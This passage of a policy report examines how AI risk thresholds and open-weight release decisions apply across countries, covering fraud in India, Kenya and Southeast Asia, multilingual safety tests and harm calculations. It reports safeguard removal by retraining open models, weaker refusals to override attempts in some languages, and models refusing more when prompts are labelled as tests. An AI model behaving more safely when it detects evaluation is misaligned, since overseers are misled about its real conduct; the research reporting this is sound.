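| Ordinary users | run the model with ready-made tools, without changing it |
| Skilled developers | retrain parts of it on a single machine |
| Professional teams | retrain the whole model and build agents around it |
| Well-resourced actors | match a developer's own expertise, data and computing power |

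These groups can help one another. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and post the altered version online, where ordinary users can download it. An assessor who tests only what a novice could do with the original model would miss this route. Tse and colleagues recommend measuring the most a well-resourced team could get the model to do after further training. They conclude that an ability acceptable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open one.

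Hardware requirements still keep some people from running the largest open models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes and would need the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. A lone novice is unlikely to own that many, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But someone with enough chips could run an altered copy and sell access to customers in any country.

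The release decision uses the same three zones. A green model may be released in full, but only if its risk would remain acceptable after malicious retraining. A yellow model needs a restricted or gradual release, and the developer suspends the release of a red model. The framework calls the zones "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "unacceptable", the same names used for the regions in British nuclear safety. The British boundaries are yearly frequencies, but Tse and colleagues attach no frequencies to theirs.

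They also recommend comparing each model with what is already available. A model that exceeds the best closed ones needs the most thorough tests and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only light checks. This can save effort, but it has the same weakness as the EU's definition of systemic risk, since a country's defences don't improve just because the best models do. Tse and colleagues recognise the related problem that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if each release looks acceptable.

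### Societal resilience as part of the threshold

The November framework adds societal resilience as a fourth dimension. Its examples include public education about misinformation, good cybersecurity infrastructure and compulsory screening of DNA orders. The other three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk the society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than the society can absorb. Tse and colleagues therefore conclude that the same capability can be above or below the threshold "depending on the resilience of the receiving society at the time of release".

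None of the American or European frameworks described so far makes a national difference part of the threshold itself in this way. However, the criterion is hard to apply because it has no unit, and Tse and colleagues want a single overall judgement instead of a test for each dimension.

An assessor could also count the same defences twice. Suppose the assessor expects a release to cause 100 extra deaths a year in a country with ordinary hospitals, and the limit is 60. Better hospitals would halve the deaths to 50, which is below the limit. If the assessor then doubled the limit to 120 because the hospitals are good, the country would seem to have a large safety margin when it has a small one. Screening of DNA orders could likewise count as part of the regulatory environment, as a reduction in P or as resilience, so the assessor has to choose one.

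Open release can make a society more resilient. Security teams can run a model on their own computers, adapt it to local systems and use it to find flaws before criminals do. Tse and colleagues accept that open release lowers the overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than attackers. A country with thousands of security engineers is much more likely to manage that than a country with fifty, even though both receive the same weights.

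### Whose resilience counts

A developer can't publish weights in only one country. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) describes widespread global adoption of Chinese open-weight models. But Tse and colleagues refer to a single "receiving society" and give no rule for a release that reaches nearly 200 societies.

The choice of rule can decide the outcome. In this invented example, the developer is based in country A, and resilience is the number of additional serious cyberattacks that a country could handle in a year without long disruption.

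| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attacks per year | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Attacks it can absorb | 400 | 60 | 5 |
| Result if judged alone | below the threshold | just below | far above |

If the developer considers only its home country, it can release the model. It can also release it if it adds the three countries together, because 270 attacks are fewer than the 465 they can absorb in total. But adding them together makes sense only if C can use A's spare capacity, and A's emergency teams can't help a hospital in C unless A sends them abroad.

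The developer could instead release a model openly only if the least resilient country could cope with its misuse. That would protect C, but there will almost always be some country that can't cope, so the rule would come close to a ban on open release of capable models. People in C would also lose the benefits, including a tool for their own defenders, without being consulted, though they might prefer to take the risk.

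The best rule probably depends on the kind of harm. An engineered infectious disease that began in C could reach A within days, so weak disease surveillance in one country endangers all of them. This is a strong reason to base the limit for biological capabilities on the least resilient country. Ransomware in C's hospitals mostly harms C, so the case for stopping a release everywhere is weaker, especially if A and B could pay to improve C's defences first.

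The framework refers to resilience at the time of release, but the weights remain available afterwards. A country that could cope when the model was released may later be at war or recovering from an earthquake. The developer can't take a released model back, so if it later turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can recommend only measures by others, such as the websites that host copies.

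### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI had to make such a decision in August 2026. Its earlier model, GLM-5.2, was already openly available and could match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on agentic tasks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Z.AI cited dual-use risks and released the successor, GLM-5.3, in stages. Vetted security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings. Z.AI then opened access more widely, including through its own online service, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations.

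This account comes from the November framework, which Z.AI helped to write. Outsiders can't judge from it how demanding the evaluations were, and it doesn't identify the partners or mention an assessment of any particular country's resilience.

A staged release gives defenders time, and during the early stages Z.AI could still close an account or stop the release. But the extra time helps more in places where organisations install updates quickly. Suppose the partners find flaws in widely used software, its makers publish fixes, and the weights are released a month later. If a country's hospitals all install updates within a month, they will all be protected against those flaws by then, but if they update once a year, at different times, only about one in twelve will be. Z.AI could reduce this gap by including security teams from less prepared countries among its partners, or by delaying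 the weights until enough organisations had installed the fixes.

TC260's guidance did not require Z.AI to do any of this, and the government has generally encouraged open release. The day after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source, though he also warned about how fast AI is advancing. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials found the risk acceptable when Chinese companies openly released GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4. October's draft export controls would exempt technology that is already public.

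Tech Policy Press also points to what China gains from open models, including the use of its technology in workflows around the world and perhaps some goodwill. Those gains may be a good reason for Beijing to accept the risk, but they are a weaker reason for a country that uses the models and has few people to repair its hospitals' computers after an attack.

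## The Global South: relying on risk assessments made elsewhere

"Global South" is a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Pacific, many of them former colonies. The Group of 77, through which they negotiate at the United Nations, has 134 members. Income per person is roughly twenty times higher in Malaysia than in Malawi, both of them members, and the threats these countries face differ just as widely. India, Kenya and the Southeast Asian states affected by scam centres all have serious problems with online crime, but the criminals, victims and available remedies differ in each. Most Global South countries use models from American and Chinese companies and have few assessments of their own.

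### India: millions of small losses

Financial fraud by phone and internet gets more official attention in India than any other misuse. Reported losses tripled from 75 billion rupees in 2023 to 228 billion in 2024, according to The Week's *Citizens lost over Rs 22 845 crore to cyber criminals in 2024* (2025). In 2025 they were 225 billion rupees (about $2.5 billion), with more than 2.4 million complaints, according to Sharma's *Over 24 Lakh Cyber Complaints, ₹22,495 Crore Fraud Reported In 2025* (2026). Better reporting may explain part of the rise from 2023 to 2024, and the figures don't show how many of the criminals used AI.

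The average fraud complaint in India in 2025 was for about 94,000 rupees, or $1,000. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A model that doubled fraud in India would add $2.5 billion of losses a year, but no single fraud would come near California's threshold.

Older people lose the most. In 2025, 103,488 senior citizens reported losing 40 billion rupees, or about 387,000 rupees each, which is four times the average, according to *Cyber Fraud* (2026). Some fell for "digital arrests", in which criminals pose as police officers or judges and keep victims on a video call until they pay. Sharma's *Citizens Lost Over ₹52,976 Crore To Cyber Frauds In 6 Years* attributes nearly 8% of losses over six years to these scams. Hindustan Times' *Digital arrests* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court opened a case on its own initiative after an elderly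 couple lost over 10 million rupees, and that by July 2026 the government was considering a dedicated law.

India's AI policy fits this kind of harm well. The electronics and IT ministry's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (MeitY, 2025) rely on existing laws instead of a new AI act. According to the law firm JSA (2025), they call for an India-specific risk framework based on "empirical evidence of harm". Responsibility would depend on what a system does, how risky it is and how much care the developer or deployer took (Republic World, 2025). Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines* criticised an earlier draft for assuming that people develop and use AI under similar circumstances everywhere.

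Officials can see from millions of complaints a year which frauds are growing and who loses money. They have no similar records of biological attacks with AI, so a framework based on observed harm may give such attacks too little weight. American company policies concentrate on rare catastrophes and neglect ordinary fraud, for which they have no threshold.

### Kenya: uncertain numbers and a new strategy

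Kenya's Communications Authority publishes quarterly counts of "cyber threat events". They rose from about 840 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 4.6 billion in the second quarter of 2025, then fell back to about 840 million in the third. The number of attackers can hardly have changed that much. Most of the events are automated attempts against badly configured systems, so an assessor can't use the counts as N, the number of serious attempts.

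Interpol's 2025 assessment for Africa is more useful for ranking threats. African police forces reported online scams most often. Ransomware, fraudulent business emails and sexual blackmail were also prominent. Interpol cites about 3,000 ransomware detections in Kenya in 2024, against almost 18,000 in South Africa. But detections depend on how many computers run security software, so Kenya's true number of attacks may be closer to South Africa's.

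Kenya's *National AI Strategy 2025–2030* is mainly a plan for developing the technology. It treats bias, misinformation, loss of privacy and dependence on foreign systems as harms, but it has no capability thresholds and creates no liability, so responsibility depends on older laws. The Data Protection Act of 2019 binds organisations that handle personal data, and the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 punishes whoever commits a cybercrime. Neither law gives Kenyan officials a clear way to decide whether a foreign company should have released a model.

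### Southeast Asia: attackers who are also victims

Scam centres are guarded compounds from which criminal groups defraud people online, and many of the workers are held there by force. In 2023 the UN human rights office cited credible estimates that at least 120,000 people were held in them in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia between $18 billion and $37 billion that year.

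The victims are also much further from the fraudsters. Brijesh Singh, a senior official in the Indian state of Maharashtra, blames compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar for organised fraud in *Digital Frauds Evolve into Cross-Border Crime Networks* (2026). The number of fraud attempts in India therefore depends partly on whether Cambodian police raid a compound and on who controls a stretch of the Myanmar border.

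The workers in these compounds differ from the novice in American company policies because, although each may have little skill, the organisation provides scripts, computers, bank accounts and as much time as they need. An AI model might let one worker write convincingly in several languages, which would increase the number of attempts per worker. Harsher penalties would do little to deter workers who are not free to leave.

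In 2023, leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted a declaration on trafficking through the abuse of technology. ASEAN's voluntary 2024 AI guide for companies recommends more human control over a system as the probability and severity of harm increase, and makes the organisations that develop and deploy AI accountable for it. The guide works for a bank that wants to use AI responsibly, but a criminal group won't follow it. Vietnam has gone further with a binding AI law, which has been in force since March 2026 and sorts systems into three levels of risk.

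### Safeguards in other languages

If a model refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Kiswahili, a test in English will make the model look safer than it is in Kenya. The international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has twice tested whether models behave differently across languages in this way.

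*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the first multilingual test. Institutes from nine jurisdictions translated over 6,000 prompts, and Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages including Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions. Native speakers then judged whether each answer was safe and relevant.

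On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Other languages did slightly worse than English, all within roughly 10 to 15% of it. The gap was largest for attempts to override instructions, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean. English did worse than other languages on privacy. The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili, so a Kenyan regulator would learn more from knowing which model people use than from the average for Kiswahili.

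The second test covered AI agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report results for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with 156 tasks per language. Kenya contributed ten of the fraud tasks. One model passed 46% of tasks on average and the other 23%. Only one of the models seemed to do slightly better in English overall, and no language was consistently safer across the kinds of task.

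Not every failure was dangerous, because agents also failed by refusing a harmless request or using a tool incorrectly. The samples were small too, so with 156 independent tasks and a pass rate around 40%, the pass rates in two languages would have to differ by about 11 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Other researchers have found larger gaps, mostly in African languages. In *LSR* (2026), models refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English but only 35% to 55% in four West African languages, including Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared prompts in ten African languages with their English translations and also found more refusals in English, although models refused more often in Amharic and Swahili than in most of the other African languages.

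Attackers may get little help even from a model that rarely refuses. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that three older open models never refused a prompt in Yoruba, but they often misunderstood the prompts, so many of their answers were useless. That protection will disappear as models get better at Yoruba, unless their safeguards improve too. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash understood the prompts and resisted misuse in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, which suggests that developers can achieve both.

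Some models refuse harmful prompts more often in other languages than in English. This table gives the share that three models refused in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) when the prompt indicated real use.

| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B (Google) | 71.9% | 79.9% | 76.4% | 74.9% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 80.9% | 76.4% | 70.4% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
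| Sarvam-M (Sarvam AI, India) | 82.4% | 80.4% | 79.9% | 80.4% | 76.9% |

Gemma refused far more often in Telugu than in English, while Qwen refused less often, so a regulator can't use a fixed factor to convert English scores into Telugu ones. The model from Sarvam, an Indian company, varied least. Every model in the study also refused more often when the prompt was openly labelled as a test. Qwen's refusal rate in Tamil rose from 64.8% to 88.4%, so an official test could make a model look much safer than it is for ordinary users.

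Automatic filters have similar gaps. In *SEA-Guard* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter scored 79.5 out of 100 in English, 74.0 in Thai and 56.6 in Burmese. The score combines how much harmful content a filter catches with how often its alarms are right. A smaller version of the filter scored 73.9 in English and 23.8 in Burmese.

The weakness of these filters also affects research. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, put 75 harmful prompts to a small Llama model in each of six languages. He recorded no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog combined. But he judged the answers with the smaller Llama Guard filter, which *SEA-Guard* found to be much less accurate in Tagalog than in English. Gaikwad acknowledges that he can't separate unsafe behaviour from errors by the filter or the translation software.

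These studies show that results in English don't reliably predict results in other languages, though their estimates of the difference vary. They mostly measure whether a model refuses. None measures how much a model would help a novice working in Kiswahili or Burmese with a biological or cybersecurity task, which is what a developer's capability threshold is about.

### Who can run the tests

A country that wants better evidence must be able to produce it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined how work was divided in the network's joint tests and in twelve African evaluation projects. Kenya moved from judging answers in the multilingual test to designing tasks in the agent test, but the paper found no record that Kenya ran the models in either test. The institutes that led the exercises also ran the models.

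In the African projects, local researchers often supplied the data, languages and ideas, while outsiders controlled the computers, money or access to the models. Such control left the local team at best partly independent. The team might be unable to repeat a test on the next version of a model, or might hesitate to publish a result that would annoy the company providing free access.

A regulator that wanted to correct an imported assessment would need to run the disputed prompts itself, as Kenya would if it disagreed with a company about safety in Kiswahili. Gaikwad's test took about two hours on a single laptop, so cost isn't always the obstacle. But the test used a small model that anyone can download. A laptop can't run the largest open models, and it can't be used to test a closed model without its safeguards.

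### Readiness in 24 countries

World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by an international organisation based in China, compares how prepared 24 countries are to manage the risks of advanced AI. It covers six dimensions:

- institutions and organisation
- technical safety and evaluation
- verification and compliance
- monitoring, early warning and response
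- accountability and governance of the wider ecosystem, such as open models and supply chains
- international coordination and capacity building.

Researchers used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has a national AI safety institute. They combined the answers into 22 indicators and gave each indicator one of five grades. The top two grades count as "relatively stable arrangements".

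The countries were strongest on institutions and weakest on technical safety, verification and accountability. About two-thirds had stable arrangements for setting standards, but only about a fifth had them for controlling how companies deploy AI, and about a quarter for reporting incidents. Fewer than 30% had them for warning other countries and holding joint exercises. A country would need these arrangements to learn quickly that a foreign assessment had been wrong.

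Only three of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's study are classed by the World Bank as low-income or lower-middle-income: India, Egypt and Ethiopia. The study leaves out Kenya, Nigeria, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. The Conference chose countries partly by how much public information they provide, and it warns readers not to apply its findings to other countries. The least documented countries may well be the least prepared, so the study may overstate how prepared the world is.

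The study also counts only rules and channels that deal specifically with AI. India's system for freezing stolen money limits the damage from AI-assisted fraud, but it would probably earn India little or no credit because it serves victims of any fraud. Yet a country can earn credit for an emergency plan that mentions AI even if its hospitals have no working backups. When the researchers find no evidence of an arrangement, they record a "no", though they acknowledge that it may exist. They don't rank countries or calculate overall scores.

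### What WHO reviews add

The WHO's Joint External Evaluations cover 19 areas, including disease surveillance, emergency response and laboratory biosecurity. National officials first score their own country, then a team of outside experts visits and agrees the final scores with them. They score each indicator from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity).

A low biosecurity score suggests that an attacker could obtain a pathogen more easily, which raises P, while a low emergency response score suggests that more people would die, which raises h. Biosafety and biosecurity were among the weakest areas in the first round of African reviews. Nigeria's average across all areas rose from 39% of the maximum in 2017 to 54% in 2023, so an assessor who used the 2017 figure in 2023 would have underestimated the country's preparedness.

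The age of the reviews is a problem for other countries as well. Kenya had its first review in 2017 and Cambodia in 2016. Myanmar's dates from 2017, four years before a military coup led thousands of doctors and nurses to leave public hospitals in protest. India had not published a review by 2024.

Even recent scores may not reliably predict performance. Researchers who compared them with deaths and detection times early in the COVID-19 pandemic found no correlation. Scores may still help a regulator decide which part of an imported assessment to question first. But the regulator can't use them as numbers in the expected-harm formula, because nobody has worked out how many lives the difference between a 2 and a 3 represents.

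### Catching attackers and recovering money

A criminal in another country is hard to arrest, and evidence on a foreign server is slow to obtain. Police usually have to ask the other government for mutual legal assistance. In 2013 advisers to President Obama found that American authorities took about ten months on average to answer such requests. The United States has assistance treaties with India, Nigeria and South Africa but not with Kenya, which has to rely on other agreements or diplomatic channels.

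Two treaties are meant to make this easier. The Budapest Convention of 2001 has about 80 members, including Nigeria and the Philippines, but India has not joined. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, would require members to help one another collect electronic evidence of serious crimes. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and human rights groups fear that governments will use it to pursue critics abroad. The Pioneer's editorial *Why India faces a cybercrime emergency* (2026) urges progress on the convention because most of the networks behind digital arrests operate outside India.

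A treaty won't help much if the other government can't or won't act. Armed groups control much of Myanmar's border, and in February 2025 Thailand tried cutting off electricity and fuel to towns there that housed scam centres. Some larger cases have succeeded because a powerful country took them on. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the head of a Cambodian conglomerate, with running forced-labour scam compounds, and seized bitcoin worth about $15 billion. A victim in Kenya who wants a share of that money has to claim it in an American court.

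Money is easier to recover at home if the victim reports the fraud quickly. Indian police speak of a "golden hour" after a fraud, according to *How gaps in banking system and policing are fuelling cyber fraud* (The Week, 2026). Criminals move the money through chains of mule accounts, which their owners lend or sell, and each transfer makes it harder to trace. India's reporting system lets banks freeze the money along the way. *Cyber fraud reporting system helped save Rs 11K crore since 2021* (Ranjan, 2026) puts the amount saved since 2021 at about 110 billion rupees and reported frauds at more than 550 billion, so the system has saved about 20% of the reported amount.

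The police have been much less successful at opening criminal cases. Indian forces registered 101,928 cybercrime cases in 2024, while victims reported about 3.6 million incidents of financial fraud. A system that automatically turns complaints into police cases, wherever in India the crime took place, had reached only a handful of states by June 2026. The Week recommends the approach of the Philippines, which passed a law in 2024 against lending accounts to criminals. The law also lets banks hold disputed money for up to 30 days.

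### Holding a foreign developer responsible

Many AI companies have no office or assets in the countries where people use their models, but Kenyan courts have allowed lawsuits against a company that argued it did not operate in Kenya. In 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that former content moderators could sue Meta there. In 2025 the High Court accepted jurisdiction over a second case against Meta, about posts that allegedly encouraged killings in Ethiopia.

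Claimants who win might still have to collect the money abroad. Most American states have laws that let courts enforce foreign judgments awarding compensation, but these laws exclude fines and other penalties. A Kenyan victim may therefore have a better chance of collecting compensation from an American developer than the Kenyan government has of collecting a fine.

Governments can also block a service. In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. All three restored access within weeks, after xAI promised better safeguards. Authorities in Europe and California were also pressing xAI at the time, so the blocks were not the only reason for its promise. But the three countries acted on a harm that none of the catastrophic-risk thresholds covers,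 and they didn't need a local office to do it.

Nigeria used a harsher method against the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2024, when it detained two executives who had come for talks. The detentions may have made the company take notice, but they also give other foreign companies a reason to stay away. Vietnam's new law takes a more orderly approach by requiring foreign providers of high-risk AI systems to have a legal contact point in the country and, in some cases, an office or an authorised representative.

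India has more leverage than most because of its size, but its law is unclear about when AI developers are liable for what users do. The Information Technology Act protects "intermediaries", which store or transmit material for other people, from some of this liability. The law firm Khaitan & Co (2025) doubts whether this definition covers AI systems. If it doesn't, a developer whose model writes a fraudulent message could face more liability than the phone company that delivers it. The committee behind India's guidelines wants Parliament to clarify this.

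None of these methods works well against an open-weight model. A government can block the developer's website or sue the company, but local copies will keep running.

### Stricter limits or wider access

Critics argue that imported thresholds neglect the harms people in poorer countries suffer. Gaikwad compares the problem with pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin, and the devices missed dangerously low oxygen in black patients almost three times as often as in white patients. He argues that AI tests likewise reflect the language, laws and institutions of the people who write them, and that more automated testing won't find a harm those people didn't list. He wants publishers to state which languages and countries their tests leave out, and he wants regular funding for evaluators from those places.

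The opposing argument is that stricter local limits would deprive these countries of models they need. In his foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, links safety in the Global South to inclusion and asks for "responsible openness" and fair access to computing power. A company that earns little in Kenya may withdraw if Kenya demands a separate assessment. In March 2024, India told companies to get permission before deploying certain models, but it withdrew the advisory after sharp criticism, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Defenders also need the models. Researchers cited in *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026) have found that language models can recognise scams accurately and explain the warning signs to a potential victim.

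For fraud, the figures support the critics' complaint but not a stricter capability threshold. Almost any modern model can write a convincing scam message, so a threshold low enough to prevent scams would rule out nearly every model. Banks and their customers would lose their scam detectors, while a scam compound in Myanmar could keep using an open model.

Other measures would do more. If a new model increased fraud in India by 10%, from 225 to 247.5 billion rupees a year, and banks still saved 20% of the money, victims' final losses would rise from 180 to 198 billion. Banks could cancel that increase by saving just over 27% instead. Better safeguards in Hindi or Kiswahili would also help without making the model less useful, as long as they don't block harmless requests. That is a real risk, since *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers 12 South Asian languages, found more refusals and unclear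 answers in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi than in Hindi or Marathi.

The case for a local restriction depends mostly on where the attacker is. If Kenya restricted a model that is good at breaking into networks, the restriction would bind Kenyan hospitals and security firms but not a ransomware gang abroad. But someone planning to release a pathogen in Nairobi would probably have to prepare at least part of the attack in Kenya, so a Kenyan restriction on a closed model could make that attack harder.

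## Whether one capability threshold can serve several countries

Countries could most easily share a capability threshold if they agreed on four things they now differ on: who the attacker is, what counts as harm, who decides how much risk is acceptable, and what to do when someone misuses a model.

| Case | Assumed attacker | What counts as harm | Who decides what is acceptable | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
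| American DNA rules | a buyer without a legitimate use | release of a dangerous pathogen | the government, through lists that suppliers apply | refusing the order, withdrawing funding |
| Export controls | mostly foreign states and their armies | damage to the exporter's security; in Europe and Britain, also repression abroad | licensing officials | refusing the licence |
| American AI developers | for biology, mostly a novice | in state law, over 50 victims or $1 billion in one incident | the developer | safeguards, fines |
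| EU Code of Practice | any malicious actor | significant effects on the Union market | the developer | fines, withdrawal from the EU market |
| British risk register | terrorists, criminals, hostile states | severe effects in the United Kingdom | no published limit for attacks | emergency planning |
| Chinese framework for open models | anyone from ordinary users to well-resourced teams | outcomes beyond a red line | the developer, allowing for society's resilience | delaying or stopping the release |
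| India | organised fraudsters | money that citizens lose | government and courts, under existing law | freezing payments |

None of these thresholds lists a government's own agencies among the attackers. European and British export rules do treat a foreign buyer's government as a possible threat to its citizens. California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, and the World Internet Conference left military uses out of its study of 24 countries. The EU AI Act bans social scoring and restricts live facial recognition by the police, but those rules are separate from its thresholds for advanced models and don't cover national security. People who mainly worry that their own government will use a model to find its critics would therefore learn little from these thresholds.

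No major framework gives a number for acceptable risk either, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), which compared the EU, China and the United States. California's figures of 50 victims and $1 billion define how severe a harm must be but don't limit how likely it may be.

### One fraud limit in two countries

Suppose countries A and B both decide that a new model must not add more than $10 million a year to fraud losses. In each country, 1% of fraud attempts succeed without the model. The model writes more convincing messages, so more victims pay. A's banks recall most of the extra payments in time, but B's banks recall payments by hand and fall behind.

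| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1 million | 3 million |
| Loss per successful fraud | $500 | $200 |
| Success rate without the model | 1% | 1% |
| Success rate with the model | 2% | 4% |
| Added harm per year | $5 million | $18 million |
| Largest tolerable rise in the success rate | 2 percentage points | 1.67 percentage points |

The added harm is 1,000,000 × $500 × 0.01 = $5 million in A and 3,000,000 × $200 × 0.03 = $18 million in B, so the same model is within the $10 million limit in A and over it in B. The largest rise allowed in each country is the limit divided by the product of attempts and loss, which is $10 million ÷ $500 million = 2 percentage points in A and $10 million ÷ $600 million = 1.67 percentage points in B.

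Those two figures are close together, so most of the difference comes from the banks. Suppose the model scores 50 on a test of persuasive writing and its effect on fraud grows in proportion to that score. A could accept a model that scored 100, but B could accept only about 28. The number and size of the frauds account for a factor of 1.2 in this gap, and B's slower recalls account for a factor of 3. If both countries used a threshold of 28, A would give up models it could safely use. If both used 100, a model at the threshold would add $36 million of fraud in B. But if B's banks worked as fast as A's, the current model would add only $6 million of fraud there, and B could accept it.

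A $10 million limit may also mean different things in the two countries. Suppose each sets its limit at 0.002% of national income. A's income is $500 billion, so its limit is still $10 million. If B's income is $100 billion, its limit is $2 million and it can tolerate a rise of only 0.33 percentage points. If B's income is $1 trillion, its limit is $20 million and it can tolerate a rise of 3.33 points. The model then passes in B because the limit is higher, with no change in the model, the fraudsters or the banks.

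Scaling by total income gives too little weight to poor people in large countries. B has 90,000 additional victims a year and A has 10,000. A $200 fraud costs someone in B who earns $2,000 a year more than a month's income, even if the model passes because B's economy is large. B's government could reasonably measure losses as a share of the victim's income instead, or accept more fraud than A would if B's citizens gain more from the model.

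The calculation assumes that the fraudsters work in the country where their victims live. If they work from a third country that allows the model, a ban in B prevents little of the $18 million in losses.

### When the harm crosses borders

An infectious pathogen spreads wherever people travel, so a country's risk depends on attackers everywhere. Suppose a successful release anywhere would kill one million people worldwide, including 50,000 in country A and 20,000 in country B. Attackers in each country make an average of one attempt a decade, or 0.1 a year. Country A requires strict safeguards, so the model raises an attempt's chance of success there by 1 in 100,000. Country B's requirements are lax, so the increase there is 1 in 1,000.

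| Added deaths per year, on average | From attackers in A | From attackers in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| In A | 0.05 | 5 | 5.05 |
| In B | 0.02 | 2 | 2.02 |

If A banned the model altogether, its average would fall only from 5.05 deaths a year to 5.00, whereas if B adopted A's safeguards instead, A's average would fall to 0.1. A's strict threshold gives it little protection while B's is lax, and an attacker in A might get around even that by opening an account in B.

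B's government has little reason to tighten its rules if it looks only at its own population. About 2 of the added deaths each year occur in B, which would be within a national limit of 5, but attackers on its territory add 100 worldwide. These averages also don't show how bad a single event would be. B's rules create a yearly chance of 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000, of a pandemic that kills a million people. British nuclear regulators treat the same probability as ten times too high for an accident that kills 100.

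For a pandemic agent, assessors therefore have to add up the risk from every country with access to the model:

ΔH = h × Σ (Nᵢ × ΔPᵢ)

Here h is the number of deaths worldwide from one successful attack, Nᵢ is the number of attempts per year in country i, and ΔPᵢ is the rise in their chance of success. Suppose the world tolerated 10 added deaths a year. If 190 countries each applied that limit to attackers on their own territory, the total could reach 1,900. If every country had 0.1 attempts a year and each successful attack killed 1,000,000 people, keeping the total at 10 would limit the rise in the chance of success to 10 ÷ (190 × 0.1 × 1,000,000), or about 1 in 1.9 million.

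Whether harm crosses borders depends more on the weapon than on the field of science. Anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person, so an attack with it would stay fairly local. Some cyberattacks spread much like a pandemic. In June 2017, a computer worm called NotPetya entered Ukrainian companies through accounting software, then crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and many others.

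*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models how AI might help people write computer worms. It identifies the main bottleneck as "elite exploits", attacks that work on widely used software, need no action by the victim and give the attacker extensive control. If a model helps people develop these, even a country with no serious hackers of its own has reason to care about every other country's threshold.

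### A dollar figure for cyberattacks and none for biology

Assessors need a baseline before they can turn a worldwide limit into a test. For cyber harm, Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), which puts individuals' direct losses at about $200 billion, businesses' losses and response costs at another $200 billion, and additional spending on defence at $100 billion.

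The business figure starts with a British survey of 2,180 companies. About 43% had suffered a breach or attack, and 16% of those had suffered a bad outcome such as stolen money. The worst incident cost this last group £8,260 on average. Spread across all companies, that is roughly $730 each. Lukosiute and colleagues triple this to allow for other incidents, which they call a subjective judgement. They then multiply by 1.4 million British companies and add the public sector in proportion to its share of the economy. Finally, they multiply by 32 because the world economy is about 32 times Britain's. They warn that this scaling may not hold, because countries differ in their industries, defences and enemies.

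India's economy is about 3.5% of the world's, so a rough estimate of its share of the $200 billion in individual losses is $7 billion. Indians reported about $2.5 billion of fraud in 2025. Many victims never report a fraud, which could explain the difference, but the worldwide figure also may not apply to India.

Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten attack routes. For password theft by phishing, for example, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 per success, which gives $80 billion. They then assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would increase attempts by 20% and that 12% of the additional attempts would succeed, which adds $19.2 billion. Their totals for all ten routes depend heavily on who can use the model.

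| Who has access | Added harm if the baseline is $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading the weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| The public, through the developer's service | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| The public, with stronger filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |

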